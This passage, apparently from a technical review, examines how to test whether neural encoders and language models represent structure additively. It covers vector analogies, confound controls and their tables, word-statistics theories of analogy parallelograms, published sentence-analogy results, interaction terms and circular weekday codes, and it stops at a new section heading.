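*No Training Required* evaluates its encoders on sentence classification, not on analogies. Zhang and McCoy don't report analogy scores for untrained networks, which makes their digit results harder to interpret. All their sequences have the same length, so an untrained linear network would satisfy all their equations and retrieve the right answer 100% of the time. Their trained networks' 99.2% shows that the encodings are additive, but it isn't evidence that training made them additive.

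McCoy and colleagues' copying network gives better evidence of learning. It uses a gated recurrent unit, which should favour right-to-left roles before training, but after training it did worse on right-to-left analogies than on left-to-right ones. This suggests that training changed how the network encodes position, though without scores from the same network before training, that is only an inference from the approximation above.

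An untrained linear network has a role-based encoding, and researchers can use it to read or edit the network's states even though the network didn't learn it. But McCoy and colleagues' original hypothesis was that networks *learn* TPRs, and testing that requires a comparison with untrained networks.

The control is to run the same quadruples through several untrained copies of the architecture with different random weights. If the trained network scores no better than these copies, the architecture is enough to explain the result. A lower score for the trained network would mean that training had introduced interactions between elements. The control also accounts for pooling and the residual stream, because the untrained copies have them too.

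### Parallelograms from word statistics

Word vectors form parallelograms of their own, and a sentence encoder can inherit them. The usual explanation starts with pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))].

Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for when it is the target and one for when it is part of another word's context. Levy and Goldberg showed that its training objective is optimal when the dot product of a target vector and a context vector equals the PMI of the two words, minus a constant. For any context word w, it follows that

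(king - queen) · context(w) = log [p(w | king) / p(w | queen)].

When the context vectors span the whole space, king - queen = man - woman holds if and only if, for every word w, the ratio of w's frequency near "king" to its frequency near "queen" equals the same ratio for "man" and "woman". For example, if "beard" is six times as common near "king" as near "queen", it must also be six times as common near "man" as near "woman". The developers of GloVe had conjectured this connection, and *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved it for vectors that reproduce the word statistics exactly.

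Ethayarajh and colleagues also give a criterion that uses only the co-occurrences of the four words. They add log p(x, y) to the PMI and show that, under further assumptions, this sum determines the distance between two word vectors. The criterion requires the four word vectors to lie in one plane and opposite sides of the quadrilateral they form to have equal lengths.

These conditions are necessary, but a crossed figure can also meet them. The steps from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and from (2, 1) to (3, 0) have the same length, and their starting points are as far apart as their endpoints. Yet the offsets, (1, 1) and (1, -1), are at right angles. The condition on ratios rules out such figures.

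Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, offer a reason why the ratios might match. They say that "king" paraphrases "man" and "royal" if it appears among the same context words as those two words together. Writing PMI(king) for the list of the word's PMI values with every context word, they show that

PMI(king) = PMI(man) + PMI(royal) + paraphrase error + dependence error.

The paraphrase error measures how far "king" is from being an exact paraphrase of "man" and "royal" together. The dependence error measures how far "man" and "royal" are from occurring independently, both overall and near each context word. "Queen" has a similar equation with "woman" and "royal". Subtracting the equation for "queen" from the one for "king" gives king - queen = man - woman, plus any remaining error.

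Allen and Hospedales also explain how vectors can add up without a true paraphrase. They consider it possible but unlikely that the errors cancel. Errors can also disappear when training compresses a list with one entry per vocabulary word into a much shorter vector. A word analogy may therefore hold among the vectors even if the underlying statistics don't match.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the parallelograms from a model of words as lists of two-valued attributes, such as royal or not royal. Each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. For example, being royal might make "crown" four times as likely to appear nearby, whatever the word's gender. Independent effects multiply, so their logarithms add, and each PMI value is a sum with one term per attribute. This gives a statistical basis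 for treating "king" as royal plus male.

In this model, vectors built from PMI satisfy the analogies exactly if they have at least as many dimensions as there are attributes. Without the logarithm in PMI, additional dimensions encode products of attributes, and the analogies can fail. On Wikipedia text, vectors built with the logarithm also solved more analogies than those built without it.

An earlier theory in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) linked dot products to PMI by supposing that the topic of a text drifts slowly through the vector space. Korchinski and colleagues object that its assumption of perfect symmetry would make the main components of the PMI matrix equally strong, when their strengths vary widely in real text.

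Vector analogies can form even if "king" never appears near "queen" in the training data. Korchinski and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences between the paired words of each relation from their Wikipedia data, and accuracy barely fell. In their model, deleting one entry per word from a matrix for N words makes a change of size about √N, whereas the components that produce the analogies have size proportional to N. The analogies depend on how each word co-occurs with the rest of the vocabulary. They acknowledge that the model is a simplification, and it doesn't account for words with several senses, such as "bank".

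None of these explanations involves roles. Consider

the king sleeps - the queen sleeps = the man sleeps - the woman sleeps.

The bindings on the two sides don't match, so no role scheme guarantees this equation, not even a bag of words. If it holds, it's probably because the vectors for the four nouns already form a parallelogram, which any encoder that applies the same linear map to every subject will preserve.

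The embedding tables of transformers contain similar regularities. Fournier and colleagues measured pairing consistency for inflections at 0.82 in BERT's token embeddings and 0.65 in GPT-2's, where 0.5 is chance. The residual stream carries these embeddings into later layers. A quadruple that makes the same replacement on both sides, such as replacing "king" with "queen" each time, doesn't depend on these regularities. Choosing fillers at random also helps because it avoids sets of words with related meanings.

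An untrained copy of the network has random embeddings as well as random layers, so it can't separate the effect of word statistics from the effect of the architecture. The analyst can separate them by keeping the trained embedding table and randomising only the layers above it.

Word statistics also produce the clusters that make offsets parallel even when the words are wrongly paired. The table gives the average cosine between offsets for several kinds of artificial word pairs that Fournier and colleagues tested in word2vec vectors.

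| Word pairs | Inflections | Derived forms | Encyclopedic | Lexical relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Same words, paired at random | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| First and second words from different relations of the same type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| First and second words from different types | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
| Random first words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
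| Random second words | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.059 |

The true pairs beat every control only for inflections. For encyclopedic relations, pairs whose first words are replaced with random ones have slightly more parallel offsets than the true pairs.

Drawing both fillers from the same list avoids this problem. Swapping the two words in one offset reverses the sign of the cosine, so if unrelated replacements occur equally often in both orders, their average cosine is zero. Zhang and McCoy used a single list of occupations for their subject and object analogies and looked for quadruples for every pair in both orders.

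### Length, punctuation and shared words

Suppose a network records only how many elements its input has, with h = n · v for some fixed vector v. It then satisfies

4,6,2 - 4,6 = 3,9,2 - 3,9

exactly. Unlike an encoder that ignores the change altogether, it has offsets that aren't zero. Both offsets equal v, so the cosine is 1 and the relative residual is 0. The network passes the corresponding right-to-left analogy just as easily, although it represents neither digits nor positions. A retrieval test can expose it, because the encoding of 3,9 ties with that of every other two-digit sequence.

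A real network may encode length alongside the digits. Adding one element to each of two sequences of equal length then gives both offsets the same length component, which inflates their cosine. To remove this effect, the analyst can average the encodings of many inputs of each length and subtract from each encoding the average for its length. A true left-to-right analogy still holds after this correction, because it subtracts one vector from both a and c and another from both b and d.

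Punctuation works the same way. If a and c end in a question mark while b and d end in a full stop, both offsets contain the effect of changing the punctuation. The problem is worse if the analyst reads the hidden state at the final token, because the punctuation mark's embedding then contributes directly to that state.

The fixed template in Zhang and McCoy's sentence test avoids most of these problems, since every sentence has the same number of words and ends in a period. But the number of tokens can still differ. A tokeniser may keep "chef" whole and split "mathematician" into pieces, which would disturb the analogies of a model that averages token vectors. The analyst should therefore match token counts.

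The relative residual corrects for the way shared words lower the plain residual, but a control with the same amount of overlap is also useful. For example, the analyst can compare the change from "the doctor will see the chef" to "the lawyer will see the chef" with two different changes in other sentences:

- Changing "doctor" to "lawyer" in "the doctor will help the pilot" makes the same replacement, so a slot-additive encoding gives a cosine of 1.
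- Changing "nurse" to "poet" in "the nurse will help the pilot" makes an unrelated replacement in the same slot, with the same number of shared words.

If the noun vectors are unrelated and equally long, the second comparison has an expected cosine of about 0. The replacements in this control shouldn't share a noun. Changing "doctor" to "lawyer" and "doctor" to "poet" would give a cosine of about 0.5 even with unrelated noun vectors, because both differences subtract the vector for "doctor".

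### Confounds and controls

| Confound | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over tokens | Analogies hold at equal lengths but not at unequal lengths | Multiply each encoding by its token count, and also score a plain average of the input embeddings |
| Embedding of the current token | Scores are high only when the token at the reading position changes | Read at a later token that is the same in all four inputs |
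| Structure built into the architecture | Untrained copies score about as well as the trained network | Run the same quadruples through several untrained copies |
| Word statistics | Analogies hold even though their bindings don't match | Make the same replacement on both sides, choose fillers at random, and test random layers on top of trained embeddings |
| Clusters of words | Randomly paired words also have parallel offsets | Draw both fillers from one list and use both orders |
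| Length | The target ties with other inputs of the same length | Match token counts, or subtract the average encoding for each length |
| Punctuation | Scores fall when all four inputs have the same punctuation | Use the same punctuation throughout |
| Shared words | The residual is small, but the relative residual is not | Compare with unrelated replacements that leave the same number of words in common |

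## Results in sentence-embedding and language models

An analogy between sentences can test for slots or for word relations. If both sides replace "doctor" with "lawyer", any slot-additive encoding satisfies the equation. If one side replaces "Amman" with "Jordan" and the other replaces "Havana" with "Cuba", the equation holds only if the model represents the difference between a capital and its country as a consistent direction. Researchers have run both kinds of test on sentence encoders and language models, but only the first kind directly tests for roles.

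### Sentence analogies in 2020

Zhu and de Melo built about a million analogies by putting word pairs from the word2vec test set into sentences. One sentence pair was "I've never been to Amman" and "I've never been to Jordan". Another, for a grammatical relation, was "Duke will play better this year" and "Duke plays better this year". They searched for the fourth sentence of each analogy twice, once excluding the three input sentences and once including them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 3CosAdd for five of their encoders.

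| Encoder | Meaning, inputs excluded | Meaning, inputs kept | Grammar, inputs excluded | Grammar, inputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe vectors | 74.5 | 41.6 | 89.9 | 40.2 |
| Skip-thought | 43.8 | 20.2 | 83.0 | 15.7 |
| InferSent, version 2 | 79.7 | 37.6 | 88.5 | 28.8 |
| BERT-Large | 48.5 | 21.3 | 86.0 | 26.4 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, transformer version | 27.7 | 6.1 | 89.3 | 4.2 |

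On grammatical analogies, the Universal Sentence Encoder did about as well as averaged GloVe vectors when the candidate answers excluded the input sentences. Including them cut its accuracy from 89.3% to 4.2%. Zhu and de Melo suspect that the search mostly finds the sentence most similar to c, the third sentence in the analogy, as Linzen found with word vectors.

The scores with the inputs kept may also contain a mistake, because they are identical for 3CosAdd and 3CosMul to four decimal places, for every encoder in both categories. With the inputs excluded, the two formulas differ by as much as 81 percentage points. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set of scores may be a copy of the other.

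None of these results are evidence about roles. The GloVe average ignores word order, yet it beat BERT-Large in every column. The best overall score with the inputs excluded, 88.7%, came from applying a discrete cosine transform to a sentence's word vectors and keeping only the zeroth coefficient. That coefficient is a rescaled sum of the vectors, so it ignores order too.

### Replacing symbols in sequences

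Zhang and McCoy made the same replacement on both sides. They trained six recurrent networks, one for each combination of three architectures (a simple recurrent network, a gated recurrent unit and an LSTM) and two tasks (copying and reversing). The inputs were sequences of six symbols from a vocabulary of 20. Every network processed all 5,000 of its test sequences correctly.

To build a quadruple, they drew c from the test sequences, chose one to three positions at random and put new symbols there to make d. They then changed all the other positions in both sequences, using the same new symbols for each, to make a and b. For example:

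- a = 9,3,7,8,12,4
- b = 9,3,0,8,12,4
- c = 2,1,7,5,10,5
- d = 2,1,0,5,10,5

Here a and c agree only in the third position, the one the analogy changes. If the effect of replacing 7 with 0 depended on the neighbouring symbols, the two offsets would differ. Because those symbols differ between the two sides, the test is stricter than one in which both sides share most of their context.

With 1,000 quadruples per network, d ranked first in 99.2% of cases. The networks therefore nearly add up separate contributions, but the result is weaker evidence of how they encode order. With sequences of equal length, the test can't distinguish left-to-right roles from right-to-left ones. An exact bag of words, which ignores order, would score 100% apart from rounding errors, because the ranking counts ties as successes.

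The networks' perfect accuracy shows that they encode order, but they may not encode it additively. For example, a network could store the symbols as a bag of words and add a small, arbitrary vector unique to each sequence, which a decoder could in principle use to put the symbols in order. In an analogy, the bag-of-words parts would cancel and the arbitrary vectors would leave a small residual, so the prediction would still be far closer to d than to any sequence with different symbols.

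No network could learn 64 million arbitrary vectors from 40,000 training sequences, so this extreme case is unrealistic. A milder mixture, with an additive code for the symbols and a less regular one for their order, is harder to rule out from the retrieval score alone. Adding the reorderings of d to the pool would reveal such a mixture. Six different symbols have 720 possible orders, and the analogy would retrieve the right one only by chance in the imaginary network. The decoders' success with encodings from fitted TPRs is better evidence against such a mixture than the analogies are.

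### Replacing nouns in sentences

For the sentence test, Zhang and McCoy combined 77 occupations and five verbs ("see", "help", "visit", "teach" and "call") in the template "the *subject* will *verb* the *object*". They tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search: ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. They also tested three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, using the final layer's hidden state at the period. A typical quadruple is:

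- a = the doctor will help the student
- b = the lawyer will help the student
- c = the doctor will see the chef
- d = the lawyer will see the chef

Of the 44,468 quadruples, 22,488 change the subject, 21,980 change the object, and none change the verb. The pool contained all 29,645 possible sentences, including a, b and c.

A search is unlikely to find d in this pool just by looking near c. The pool contains 156 sentences that differ from c by one word (76 in the subject, four in the verb and 76 in the object), and only one of them is d. A search that ignored the offset would return c. Even with c excluded, 155 wrong candidates would share as many words with c as d does.

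Zhang and McCoy chart each model's accuracy but give no figures for the sentence models in their text. For ModernBERT, the average cosine between matching changes of subject is 0.89. If the offsets are equally long, the prediction is about 0.47 offset lengths from d, and any sentence at least one offset length from d is at least 0.53 offset lengths from the prediction. So d should rank first by straight-line distance unless the pool contains a sentence unusually similar to it. The most likely errors are near-synonyms, since the list of occupations includes "author", "writer" and "novelist".

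Zhang and McCoy don't report the cosine between unrelated changes of subject, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.89 is specific to the replacement.

### Offsets computed from a fitted TPR

Zhang and McCoy then repeated the test without using the encodings of a and b. From a TPR fitted to each model, they computed the offset that should result from replacing "doctor" with "lawyer" as the subject:

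W vec((f(lawyer) - f(doctor)) ⊗ r(subject)).

Adding this vector to the encoding of c gave a new prediction for d. For both sequences and sentences, these predictions were at least as accurate as those from the usual method. Each analogy also required only one encoding instead of three, although fitting the TPR first required encoding 23,717 sentences.

In ModernBERT, the computed offsets had an average cosine of 0.94 with the measured ones, higher than the 0.89 between the measured offsets themselves. A simple model of the errors predicts almost exactly this. Suppose each measured offset is a shared vector s plus an error, where all the errors have the same length and are at right angles to s and to each other. If s makes up a fraction ρ of an offset's squared length, then

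cosine between two measured offsets = ρ,

cosine between a measured offset and s = √ρ.

For ρ = 0.89, √ρ is 0.943. The fitted TPR therefore seems to recover nearly all of the part that the offsets share.

The same model explains why computed offsets can do better at retrieval. An ordinary analogy combines the errors of two measured offsets, while a computed offset leaves only the error in the step from c to d. This reduces the prediction error by a factor of √2, from 0.47 offset lengths to 0.33. The advantage should be greater in the language models, because the fitted TPRs account for 64–74% of the variance in those models and 90–94% in the embedding models.

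But the better predictions don't require fillers or roles. The change from "doctor" to "lawyer" can occur with 385 combinations of verb and object. Averaging the measured offset over many of them would also remove most of the error, without assuming that the same vector represents "lawyer" in more than one role. The computed offsets would have to be more accurate than these averages to show that the TPR contributes something more.

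### Grammatical roles or word positions

Zhang and McCoy call their roles subject, verb and object, but in their template the subject is always the second word and the object always the sixth. A model that encodes only word positions would therefore satisfy the same analogies, as would one that encodes the agent (who sees) and the patient (who is seen).

Passive sentences could separate these possibilities. Keep the first pair fixed:

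a - b = the doctor will see the chef - the lawyer will see the chef

and compare two choices for the other pair:

1. c - d = the doctor will be seen by the chef - the lawyer will be seen by the chef
2. c - d = the chef will be seen by the doctor - the chef will be seen by the lawyer

| Role scheme | Doctor or lawyer seen by the chef | Chef seen by the doctor or lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Word position from the left | holds | fails |
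| Grammatical subject and object | holds | fails |
| Agent and patient | fails | holds |
| Bag of words | holds | holds |

The two versions contain the same words and have the same lengths, so an encoding that ignores word order gives both the same residual. The analyst could separate grammatical subject from position counted from the left by adding "tomorrow" to the start of c and d in the original active version. This moves the subject from second to third place without changing its grammatical role. Zhang and McCoy already use active and passive sentences in an activation-patching experiment, so this kind of test would need little new material.

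The sentence pool detects a failure to encode order better than the sequence pool does, because it contains every target with its subject and object swapped. An exact bag of words would still get full credit, since the two versions would tie, but a transformer will rarely produce an exact tie. If order barely affected its encodings, small errors would decide between "the lawyer will see the chef" and "the chef will see the lawyer", and it would choose wrongly about half the time. An accuracy well above 50% would therefore show that the model distinguishes the two.

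This argument depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Zhang and McCoy loaded the embedding models in bfloat16, a number format in which neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart. Sentences built from one template are similar, so their cosines are likely to be close to 1. They don't state the precision of the cosines. If they computed those in bfloat16 too, close competitors could tie with d, and each tie would count in the model's favour. Computing the cosines at higher precision and splitting the credit for ties would remove the doubt.

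The quadruples also overlap. Zhang and McCoy tried both orders of each pair of nouns and stopped at the first matching pair of sentences. Both orders give the same four sentences, so the 44,468 quadruples contain at most 22,234 different parallelograms, all drawn from 2,966 test sentences. A confidence interval that treated every quadruple as independent would be too narrow.

Some of these parallelograms are also easier than others. In subject analogies, the second pair must have a different combination of verb and object, but it may keep the same verb, which happens about a fifth of the time if matches are spread evenly. If a model's encoding of "the doctor will help" has content that isn't in "doctor" or "help" alone, that content appears on both sides and cancels when the verb is the same, so the analogy can't reveal it. Reporting the residuals separately for matching and differing verbs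 would show whether subjects and verbs interact.

### Additive predictions for unseen combinations

Other tests of slots use many encodings at once. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) first measure how closely the known attributes of inputs are linearly related to their embeddings. They use canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of each that correlate most strongly. They then reconstruct the embeddings of attribute combinations left out of the fit by adding up each attribute's contribution, and score the result by distance, cosine and retrieval.

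A vector analogy is the smallest case of this second step. Two attributes with two values each give four combinations. If three are known, the additive prediction for the fourth is c - a + b. A larger fit estimates each contribution from many inputs, which averages out errors as the fitted TPRs above do.

Guo and colleagues apply their method to sentences, knowledge graphs and words, and track the results across model layers and training stages. Comparing layers matters for language models because Zhang and McCoy's analogies use only the final layer, which mainly serves to predict the next token. Guo and colleagues argue that static word vectors such as word2vec's are too compositional, while transformers put little limit on how far context can shift a meaning. If they are right, slot analogies should be least reliable for phrases whose words change each other's meaning. A template of occupations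 and everyday verbs avoids most such phrases.

Two-word compounds are a harder case. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) compares six rules for predicting a compound's embedding from the embeddings u and v of its two words. The rules differ in whether they would satisfy slot analogies:

- Simple addition, u + v, satisfies them but ignores order, so "horse race" and "race horse" get the same vector.
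- Weighted addition, αu + βv, also satisfies them. It is a TPR in which each role vector is a single number, and it distinguishes the two compounds if α and β differ.
- Multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate breaks them. Replacing u with u′ changes the result by (u′ - u) ∘ v, where ∘ is the coordinate-wise product, so the offset depends on the other word.
- Dilation, which stretches one vector in the direction of the other, breaks them for the same reason.

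Comparing how well these rules fit therefore tests additivity indirectly. This test is more demanding than an analogy because the rules start from the embeddings of the words on their own. A model could encode compounds as exact sums and still fail if the vector that "horse" adds to a compound differs from the embedding of "horse" alone.

Domains other than language also have natural slots. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* reports that a network trained on the board game Othello represents the board through separate vectors for squares and colours, which a matrix binds together. A corresponding analogy test would involve changing the colour of the same square on two boards that differ elsewhere and comparing the offsets.

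### Arithmetic with word relations

Most of the vector arithmetic found inside language models concerns relations between words. In an early example, Merullo and colleagues (2023) found a vector that acts like the instruction "get the capital". According to *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025), adding this vector to the embedding of "Poland" or "China" produces the correct capital.

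If t is the relation vector, then Warsaw = Poland + t and Beijing = China + t, which gives

Poland - Warsaw = China - Beijing.

All four words are different, so this equation doesn't follow from any role scheme. A model could satisfy it without consistently marking "Poland" as the subject of a sentence, and a model with perfectly additive slots could place the capitals so irregularly that no single t worked.

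*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* offers a theory of where such vectors come from. The theory covers prompts with several example pairs followed by a query, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo, Poland". If a transformer can extract a vector for the task from the examples, it only has to add that vector to the query word's vector to get the answer, and the residual stream makes this addition easy.

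Hidden states contain much more than the relation being tested, and this can hide a regularity. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) tested analogies such as Athens - Greece + China = Beijing in Llama-2-7b, a 2023 language model. The nearest neighbour was correct 47% of the time with the raw hidden states. First transforming the hidden states with the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings raised accuracy to 80%.

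If the analogy equation has error e, then after a linear map M the error is Me, which can be small even when e is large. The relation may hold closely in the part of the hidden state that carries meaning, while information about spelling or context adds error in the rest. A map that discarded everything would also remove the error, but all the candidates would then tie. The gain in retrieval therefore shows that these heads preserve what distinguishes one city from another. Earlier work had selected the heads because they copy meanings, so the gain is less likely to come from tuning the map to the analogies.

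Feucht and colleagues also used heads that copy literal tokens. Those heads support analogies of word form, such as coding - code + dance = dancing. Solving such an analogy is weak evidence that a model encodes meaning because, as Petersen and colleagues point out, anyone who knows that "try" becomes "trying" can turn the made-up verb "zoop" into "zooping".

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) scores the results of relation arithmetic using models that translate a hidden state into a written description. It takes 573 word pairs from the word2vec test set, combines pairs that share a relation and computes a predicted vector for each combination. After filtering, 30,176 combinations remain. If descriptions are compositional, the description of king - man + woman should fit a queen.

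This method needs no candidate pool, and a description can show what went wrong when the prediction is wrong. However, the translating model may describe an unusual vector badly even when the arithmetic works. Comparing the description of the predicted vector with a description of the real hidden state for "queen" would help to distinguish translation errors from arithmetic failures.

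## What a failed analogy can mean

The equation can fail for a carefully scored quadruple for several reasons. The network may use a different role scheme, or its slots may affect one another. The hidden state may hold a result the network computed from the slots, or normalisation may have distorted an additive code. Information about roles may be too weak to detect alongside information about the words, or there may be no systematic structure at all. Further tests can distinguish between most of these explanations.

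### A different role scheme

McCoy and colleagues trained a recurrent network to reverse sequences of digits. When they replaced its encoder with fitted TPRs, the decoder was right 99% of the time with right-to-left roles and 6% of the time with left-to-right roles. Someone who tested this network only with left-to-right analogies, such as 4,6,2 - 4,6 = 3,9,2 - 3,9, would probably see them fail and might conclude that the network had no role structure. Testing a right-to-left analogy, such as 4,6,2 - 6,2 = 4,3,9 - 3,9, would correct the mistake.

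Starting the retest with four inputs of equal length saves time. At a fixed length, any scheme that assigns roles by position alone, including one the analyst hasn't thought of, such as distance from the middle, guarantees that 2,5,7 - 2,1,7 = 3,5,0 - 3,1,0. If this equation fails, the only role schemes left are those in which a digit's role depends on the other digits, such as schemes based on neighbours or value-based trees.

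Neighbour roles have a recognisable pattern of failures. Each binding involves a digit and the digits beside it, so digits three or more places apart never share a binding. The scheme therefore guarantees

2,5,7,1,4 - 3,5,7,1,4 = 2,5,7,1,8 - 3,5,7,1,8,

but not the corresponding equation in which the second digit changes from 5 to 8 instead of the fifth from 4 to 8.

### Slots that interact

The effect of an object may depend on its verb. Replacing "ball" with "bucket" changes the meaning of "carry the ball" in one way and of "kick the ball" in quite another. To measure this, average the encodings over a complete grid of verbs x and objects y, and write

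h(x,y) = m + u(x) + v(y) + w(x,y).

Here m is the average of all the encodings, u(x) is the average for verb x minus m, and v(y) is the average for object y minus m. These three terms are the best slot-additive fit, and the remainder w(x,y) is the interaction term. Statisticians call this the functional ANOVA decomposition. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to hidden states with three slots.

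Take four made-up encodings:

| Phrase | Encoding | Additive fit | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry the ball | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| carry the bucket | (2, 5) | (3, 6) | (-1, -1) |
| kick the ball | (6, 1) | (7, 2) | (-1, -1) |
| kick the bucket | (10, 9) | (9, 8) | (1, 1) |

A code can be mostly additive and still do badly on an analogy. Changing "ball" to "bucket" adds (0, 4) after "carry" but (4, 8) after "kick", so the analogy misses by (4, 4). The additive parts cancel, so the error comes entirely from the four interaction terms. These terms account for only 9% of the variation among the encodings, compared with an average of a third for four unrelated vectors, yet the relative residual is 0.82.

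All four interaction terms have the same length, so we can't tell from this grid that "kick the bucket" is the unusual combination. A single unusual combination can be identified in a larger grid. With 5 verbs and 77 objects, its own interaction term contains 79% of its deviation, and each of the other terms contains at most 20%.

Zhang and McCoy's results give a rough idea of how large interactions are in real models. Their fitted TPRs can reproduce any slot-additive code for the sentence template, so any variance the TPRs miss must come from interactions or fitting error. The TPRs miss 6–10% of the variance in the embedding models and 26–36% in the language models. The same calculation is less reliable for ordinary text because, as Guo and colleagues point out, the analyst's list of attributes may be incomplete, and a missing attribute can look like an interaction.

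### States that hold a computed result

A prompt such as "three days from Monday is" has two slots, the number of days and the starting day. Suppose the hidden state records only the answer, and that the answers lie evenly around a circle. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and let day k have the vector

c(k) = (cos(360°k/7), sin(360°k/7)).

Changing the starting day from Monday to Tuesday changes the answer from Monday to Tuesday if the prompt begins "seven days from", and from Thursday to Friday if it begins "three days from". A slot-additive code would give these two changes the same offset. On the circle, each step from one day to the next turns 51.4° from the step before. These two offsets are three steps apart, so the angle between them is 154.3° and their cosine is -0.90. The relative residual is 1.95, and the worst possible value is 2.

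A retrieval test makes the code look even worse. The predicted term, Thursday - Monday + Tuesday, lies closest to Thursday. If the search excludes the three inputs, it returns Wednesday, the day before Thursday, instead of Friday, the day after. Yet the code is perfectly regular, because the same rotation turns every day into the next.

The seven vectors add up to zero, so averaging over all starting days gives zero for every number of days, and averaging over the numbers gives zero for every starting day. The best additive fit therefore puts all 49 prompts at the centre of the circle, and the entire code is interaction. The same argument applies to codes that aren't circular. As the starting day runs through the week, so does the answer, so any code for the answer has the same average for every number of days.

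Arora and colleagues found this kind of state in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer language model. One of their prompts mentions a conference between January 13 and March 13, and the model has to give the date that is the same interval after May 13. To do this, it has to work out the interval from the first two months and add it to the third. In the middle layers, the interaction between the first two months at the last token reflected the interval. Around layers 17 and 18, the three-way interaction among the months began to reflect the answer.

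They then kept only the average state and the three-way interaction, discarding all the additive terms. At later layers this improved the model's accuracy, so the part of the state that breaks slot analogies was enough to produce the answer. But the model doesn't always use a regular interaction. The other two pairs of months also had interactions that tracked the interval between the two months, and removing those barely changed the accuracy.

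### Circles of weekdays and months

Language models also place the words for days and months on circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found such circles in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. On 144 questions like "Four months from January is", Llama got 143 right and Mistral 125. On 49 weekday questions, Llama got 29 right and Mistral 31.

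Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral and Llama use the circle by moving the starting day to another day's position on it and replacing the rest of that token's state with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole state from another prompt.

These circles represent fillers, so a slot analogy that replaces Monday with Tuesday in two sentences can still hold. The equation Monday - Tuesday = Thursday - Friday fails, but it compares two different replacements.

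Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) provide evidence for both halves of this distinction in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart around the centre of the circle. They also took web excerpts ending in a weekday and substituted each of the other six days. Changing the excerpt mostly moved all seven points together, as expected from a slot-additive code. Subtracting each excerpt's average over the seven days reduced the scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. Part of this regularity may come from the weekday's own token embedding, because they read the state at that token.

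Engels and colleagues had suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, since "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues found that adding clock times shifted a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3°, and that phrases about the weather shifted it about as much. Steering the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. The weekdays therefore look more like seven separate points than a continuous scale, but the analogy between different days fails in both cases.

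Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why some words form circles and others parallelograms. Parallelograms come from nearly independent attributes, such as gender and royalty. Circles arise when the co-occurrence frequency of two words depends only on their distance around a cycle, as it roughly does for months. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other symmetries and derive a spherical arrangement for objects in the night sky. On a sphere, as on a circle, the direction of a step depends on where it starts.

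Karkada and colleagues' theory also predicts coordinates that oscillate two or more times per cycle, which make the circle harder to detect in the full hidden state. For seven days there can be three pairs of coordinates, with one, two and three oscillations per week. If their squared strengths are in the ratio 1 : 1/4 : 1/9, the cosine between the Monday–Tuesday and Thursday–Friday offsets rises from -0.90 for the circle alone to -0.22. If they are equally strong, the cosine is 0, as for unrelated vectors, so a cosine near zero doesn't rule out a circle.

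A better test is to subtract the average, project the days onto the plane of the suspected circle and check whether each day follows from the two before it:

c(k+1) = 1.25 c(k) - c(k-1).

The factor is 2 cos(51.4°). Fitting a general linear map to all seven days in the full state would not be evidence for the rule, because for any seven linearly independent vectors, some linear map sends each one to the next. The rule has to predict days that the analyst left out of the fit.

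### Normalisation

Many networks normalise their hidden states. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, while a common variant skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The subtraction is linear, so it preserves analogies, but the division can break them, as can rescaling encodings to length one.

Let the four encodings share a first coordinate L, and let each of two slots add 1 or 0 in a coordinate of its own:

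a = (L, 1, 1), b = (L, 0, 1), c = (L, 1, 0), d = (L, 0, 0).

Both offsets are (0, 1, 0), so the analogy holds exactly. Dividing each vector by its length gives the following errors:

| Shared part L | Relative residual after rescaling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.007 |

The error falls roughly with the square of L. Arora and colleagues note that hidden states grow with depth mainly because their average grows, so normalisation alone is unlikely to explain a large failure in a late layer. It could explain one if the analyst subtracts the average encoding before rescaling.

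The simplest remedy is to read the vectors before the network normalises them. If only the rescaled vectors are available, the analyst can look for four positive scaling factors, one for each vector, that restore the equation. If the code is additive, the vectors' original lengths are one such set of factors. Four unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional hidden state would almost never have one.

### Faint role information

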